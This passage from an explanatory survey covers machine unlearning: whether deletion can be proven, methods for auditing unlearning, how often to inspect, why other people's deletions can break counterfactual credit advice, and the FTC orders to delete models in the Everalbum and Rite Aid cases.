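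They conclude that nobody can prove a model has unlearned data by examining its parameters, or the values those parameters took during training. An organisation can at most show that it ran a particular unlearning procedure, and only if the procedure allows outsiders to check it. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a given program correctly.

The argument is weaker for a simple credit model. If the bank committed to its data before D's request and there is no borrower F, an expert can retrain without D, get a weight of 1/9, and catch a bank still using −1/27. Forging also depends on the freedom to choose which records go into each batch. Thudi and colleagues leave limits on the order of the data to future work. Requiring a random seed fixed in advance might make forging much harder.

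A forged log would also mislead the refused applicant by suggesting that training without D leads to the same model, and so to the same refusal. The forger chose the batches to reproduce the old model, but she needs to know what ordinary training without D usually produces. Finding that out requires retraining without D using many random seeds.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Researchers are still looking for ways to test the model itself, which could at least catch an organisation that ignored a deletion request or carried it out badly. Some earlier checks planted marked records before training and later tested whether the model still reacted to the mark. But people rarely know before training that they will want their data erased, and showing that a marked record is gone gives little evidence that an ordinary one is.

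*TAPE* (Wang, Liu and Tian, 2025) compares a model's outputs before and after a deletion. The person who requested the deletion sends the same test cases to both versions of the model. A second model, trained on simulated deletions, then tries to reconstruct the erased records from the differences in output. The simulations use a simplified influence estimate that omits the curvature term.

After 20 photographs were deleted from CIFAR-10, the method's verification score was 97.44%, while a leading method based on planted marks scored zero on ordinary photographs. The newer method scored 84.40% after two photographs were deleted from another image collection. Its check took 113 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 673 seconds for the older method, which has to be involved in the original training.

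Wang and colleagues tried requests covering up to 100 records, and the results were weaker for larger requests. The method also alters the images slightly to make their removal easier to detect. In a test that left the original images in the remaining data, it worked poorly unless the alterations were large enough. The method would be harder for a bank customer to use, because she has one row of numbers, whereas the CIFAR-10 tests used a local collection of about 250 images, and because any other updates to the bank's model at the same time would also change its outputs.

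Membership inference is a more common check. If an attack fails to detect that a record was in the training data, the auditor counts the record as forgotten. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this is a mistake because such attacks are trained to separate records used in training from records not used in training. Unlearning can leave a record that resembles neither group, so the attack may fail only because it was built for a different problem.

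Their alternative uses the model's internal representations of the erased records. It treats the records as a mixture of two groups, one resembling training records and the other resembling records the model never saw, and estimates the share in the second group. The table gives the range of estimates across eight combinations of image data, network and amount erased.

| How the developer removed the records | Estimated share forgotten |
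|---|---|
| Full retraining | 90–94% |
| Scrub | 62–78% |
| Further training on the remaining records | 55–69% |
| Fisher | 33–45% |

Scrub and Fisher are two approximate unlearning methods. The correct estimate for full retraining is 100%, so the method makes an organisation that did retrain fully look as if it had left 6% to 10% of the job undone. Existing attacks were less accurate, with estimates ranging from 10% to 87% for one fully retrained network. All of these errors understate forgetting, whereas Sun and colleagues warn mainly about overstating it. Nobody knows the true figures for the approximate methods, so the experiments don't show how often a failed attack leads an auditor to accept a bad deletion.

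The estimates become stable only when about 200 records have been erased, and the auditor needs access to the model's internals. These requirements might suit a regulator checking that a bank had removed a whole branch's loans, but not one borrower checking on his own.

### Testing the unlearning method

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the procedure instead of a single finished model, which fits better with the conclusion that Thudi and colleagues reached. In their main test on photographs, the auditor does the following:

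1. Set aside 4,500 images and add a random half of them to the rest of the training data.
2. Train the model, then run the unlearning method on that half.
3. Look at the finished model and guess which images were in the half it was supposed to forget. The auditor may skip the hardest cases.
4. Repeat with new random halves, and convert the share of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be no better than chance. The table gives the lower bounds for three methods that have no valid guarantee for these networks. The auditor picked the images at random in one version of the photograph test, while in the other the picked images came mostly from different categories than the remaining ones.

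| Method | Photographs, random | Photographs, separate categories | Shakespeare's plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Training to do worse on the erased data | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Influence-style update with added noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

At an ε of 10, some outcomes can already be 22,000 times as likely with one model as with the other, so most of these figures amount to no guarantee. The proof for the influence-style update assumes a convex loss, which the network doesn't have, so a bank could cite the proof in good faith and still leave the erased records easy to detect. Good results on other data aren't reliable evidence either, since the method in the second row got 0.17 on the plays and about 80 on photographs.

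Two methods whose guarantees do hold for neural networks had very low bounds. For one of them, the bound stayed near zero even when the guarantee was as loose as ε = 100,000, which suggests that the test misses a lot. The test can therefore refute a claim of deletion by finding a high bound, but it can't confirm one. The main results also cover only guarantees with δ = 0. The auditor had to train and unlearn at least 60 times for each method without a guarantee, which would be practical for a credit model but not for a large language model.

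### How often should anyone inspect?

Thorough unlearning usually makes a model less accurate, so an organisation has a reason to unlearn less thoroughly than it should. Lin and colleagues model this as a game between the organisation and an auditor. The organisation chooses how strictly to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. If any test fails, the organisation pays a fine and has to do the unlearning properly.

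They assume that the loss of accuracy is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the data that people want erased. At the same ε, doubling that share makes the loss four times as large. The organisation therefore unlearns less strictly as requests increase. This makes its failures easier to detect, so the auditor may do best by inspecting less, even though people want more data erased.

The model supports telling organisations in advance how intensively the auditor will inspect. In simulations based on real data, announced inspections raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the organisation's by up to 75% over an existing approach. The first figure is hard to interpret because a small starting value can produce a very large percentage gain. These payoffs combine fines, inspection costs and accuracy, so they don't measure how much better off a past borrower would be. The case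 for announcing inspections is plausible but depends on organisations responding to fines as the model assumes.

### When other people's deletions break good advice

Deletion can also harm applicants who accept a refusal and try to do better next time. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of an applicant who learns from a lender that they need to raise their salary by $5,000. While the applicant works towards this, other people have their data deleted, the lender updates its model, and the extra $5,000 is no longer enough.

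The five-borrower model gives an extreme example. It gives higher scores to people with lower incomes, so the applicant at x = 1 would be advised to earn less. Suppose she lowers her income to x = −1, where her score is +0.037. Then D has his record erased. Her new score is −0.111 and the bank refuses her, although it would now have approved her at her old income.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. *Outcome instability* is the change in the model's output for someone who followed the original advice:

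Δ = |old model's output for the advised file − new model's output for the same file|

For a yes-or-no decision, Δ is 1 if the advice has stopped working and 0 if it still works. *Action instability* is the distance between the old advice and the advice the new model would give. In the example, the applicant's score changed by 0.148, and the decision changed with it.

They tested this on data about US law students and home-equity borrowers, giving advice to everyone whose predicted score was below the median. They then searched for up to 14 training records whose deletion would make the advice fail for as many people as possible. With a linear model, deleting five records was enough to spoil up to 95% of the advice. With a model that imitates a very wide neural network, it took about nine. (The paper's abstract says two records, and its introduction says one.)

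These are worst cases. Deleting records at random did far less damage, and real requests are unlikely to come from exactly the five people whose deletions do the most harm. The effect is probably so large because this kind of advice recommends the smallest change that reaches the target. Everyone who follows it therefore ends up close to the cutoff, and a small shift in the model can push nearly all of them back over it. Leaving the most influential records out of training from the start reduced the failures by at most six percentage points.

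Krishna and colleagues build a safety margin into the advice. They look for the smallest change to a person's file that would still lead to approval after the deletion of *any* k training records. Checking every group of k records is impossible, so they use influence estimates:

1. For a proposed new file, estimate how much deleting each training record would lower its score.
2. Add up the k largest reductions and subtract the total from the current score.
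3. If the result is still on the right side of the threshold, accept the file. Otherwise, look for a larger change.

If the bank expects at most ten deletions, and each could lower the estimate by 0.001, the advice should aim for 0.81 instead of 0.80. Adding up the effects of single deletions can understate the effect of deleting a group, as it did for D and E, so the method includes an extra margin. Krishna and colleagues prove that for regularised logistic regression, a suitable margin makes the advice safe against any k deletions, whenever such advice exists. The extra effort required is at most proportional to k/n, where n is the number of training records. With 20,000 loans and ten deletions, the extra effort should usually be small.

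The researchers deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the records at random. For logistic regression, the advice kept working for everyone in almost every test. The table compares the average size of the change people would have to make, measured as a distance between the old and new files.

| Data | Logistic regression, ordinary advice | Logistic regression, safer advice | Neural network, ordinary advice | Neural network, safer advice |
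|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 2.76 |
| Bail | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.07 |
| Income | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 4.06 |

For logistic regression on the two larger data sets, the safer advice required only 10% to 12% more change than the riskier advice. For neural networks, it required two to four times as much change and was also less reliable. Someone told to raise their income by $20,000 instead of $5,000 might reasonably choose the riskier advice.

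The margin covers only deletions, but the bank may also add new loans to its data or raise its threshold. A simpler protection would be for the bank to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as a year, by using the model that produced the advice to judge anyone who followed it. The bank would take on a little more risk, but the applicant could rely on the advice during that period.

### Orders to delete a model

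The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than individual erasure and ordered companies to destroy models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them indefinitely. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those files, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos. It also had to get people's express consent before using face recognition on their files.

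The order gave former users the deletion they had been promised. It also avoided the difficulties of unlearning, because once a model is deleted, nobody has to prove that someone's photos no longer affect it. But the complaint was about how the company had obtained and kept the data, not about a decision a model had made about anyone.

The case of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, is closer to a disputed decision. The company used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for shoplifters. According to *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, by the US privacy group EPIC, employees recorded thousands of false matches, and the company used the system disproportionately in stores in mostly non-white neighbourhoods. In December 2023, the FTC (2023) announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for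 five years.

The FTC also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies Using Biometric AI Systems* adds that the company must notify people when a system processes their biometric information and when the company takes any action affecting them because of that system.

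If the system had wrongly flagged a customer, the ban and the deletion kept that system from flagging her again, but they didn't establish that the flag was wrong. The duty to notify is more useful for contesting later decisions, because a person can't dispute a match she doesn't know about.

If a regulator ordered the bank to delete its credit model, the refused applicant would be in a similar position. She could apply again under whatever replaced it, but the order wouldn't reverse her refusal and could destroy the evidence she needed to challenge it. Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person ask an organisation to keep data about her that it would otherwise delete, if she needs the data for a legal claim. This right doesn't cover the model or data about other borrowers' loans. A regulator could preserve that evidence by ordering the bank to stop using the model immediately and having an independent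 expert keep a sealed copy of the model and its training data until the open disputes are over.
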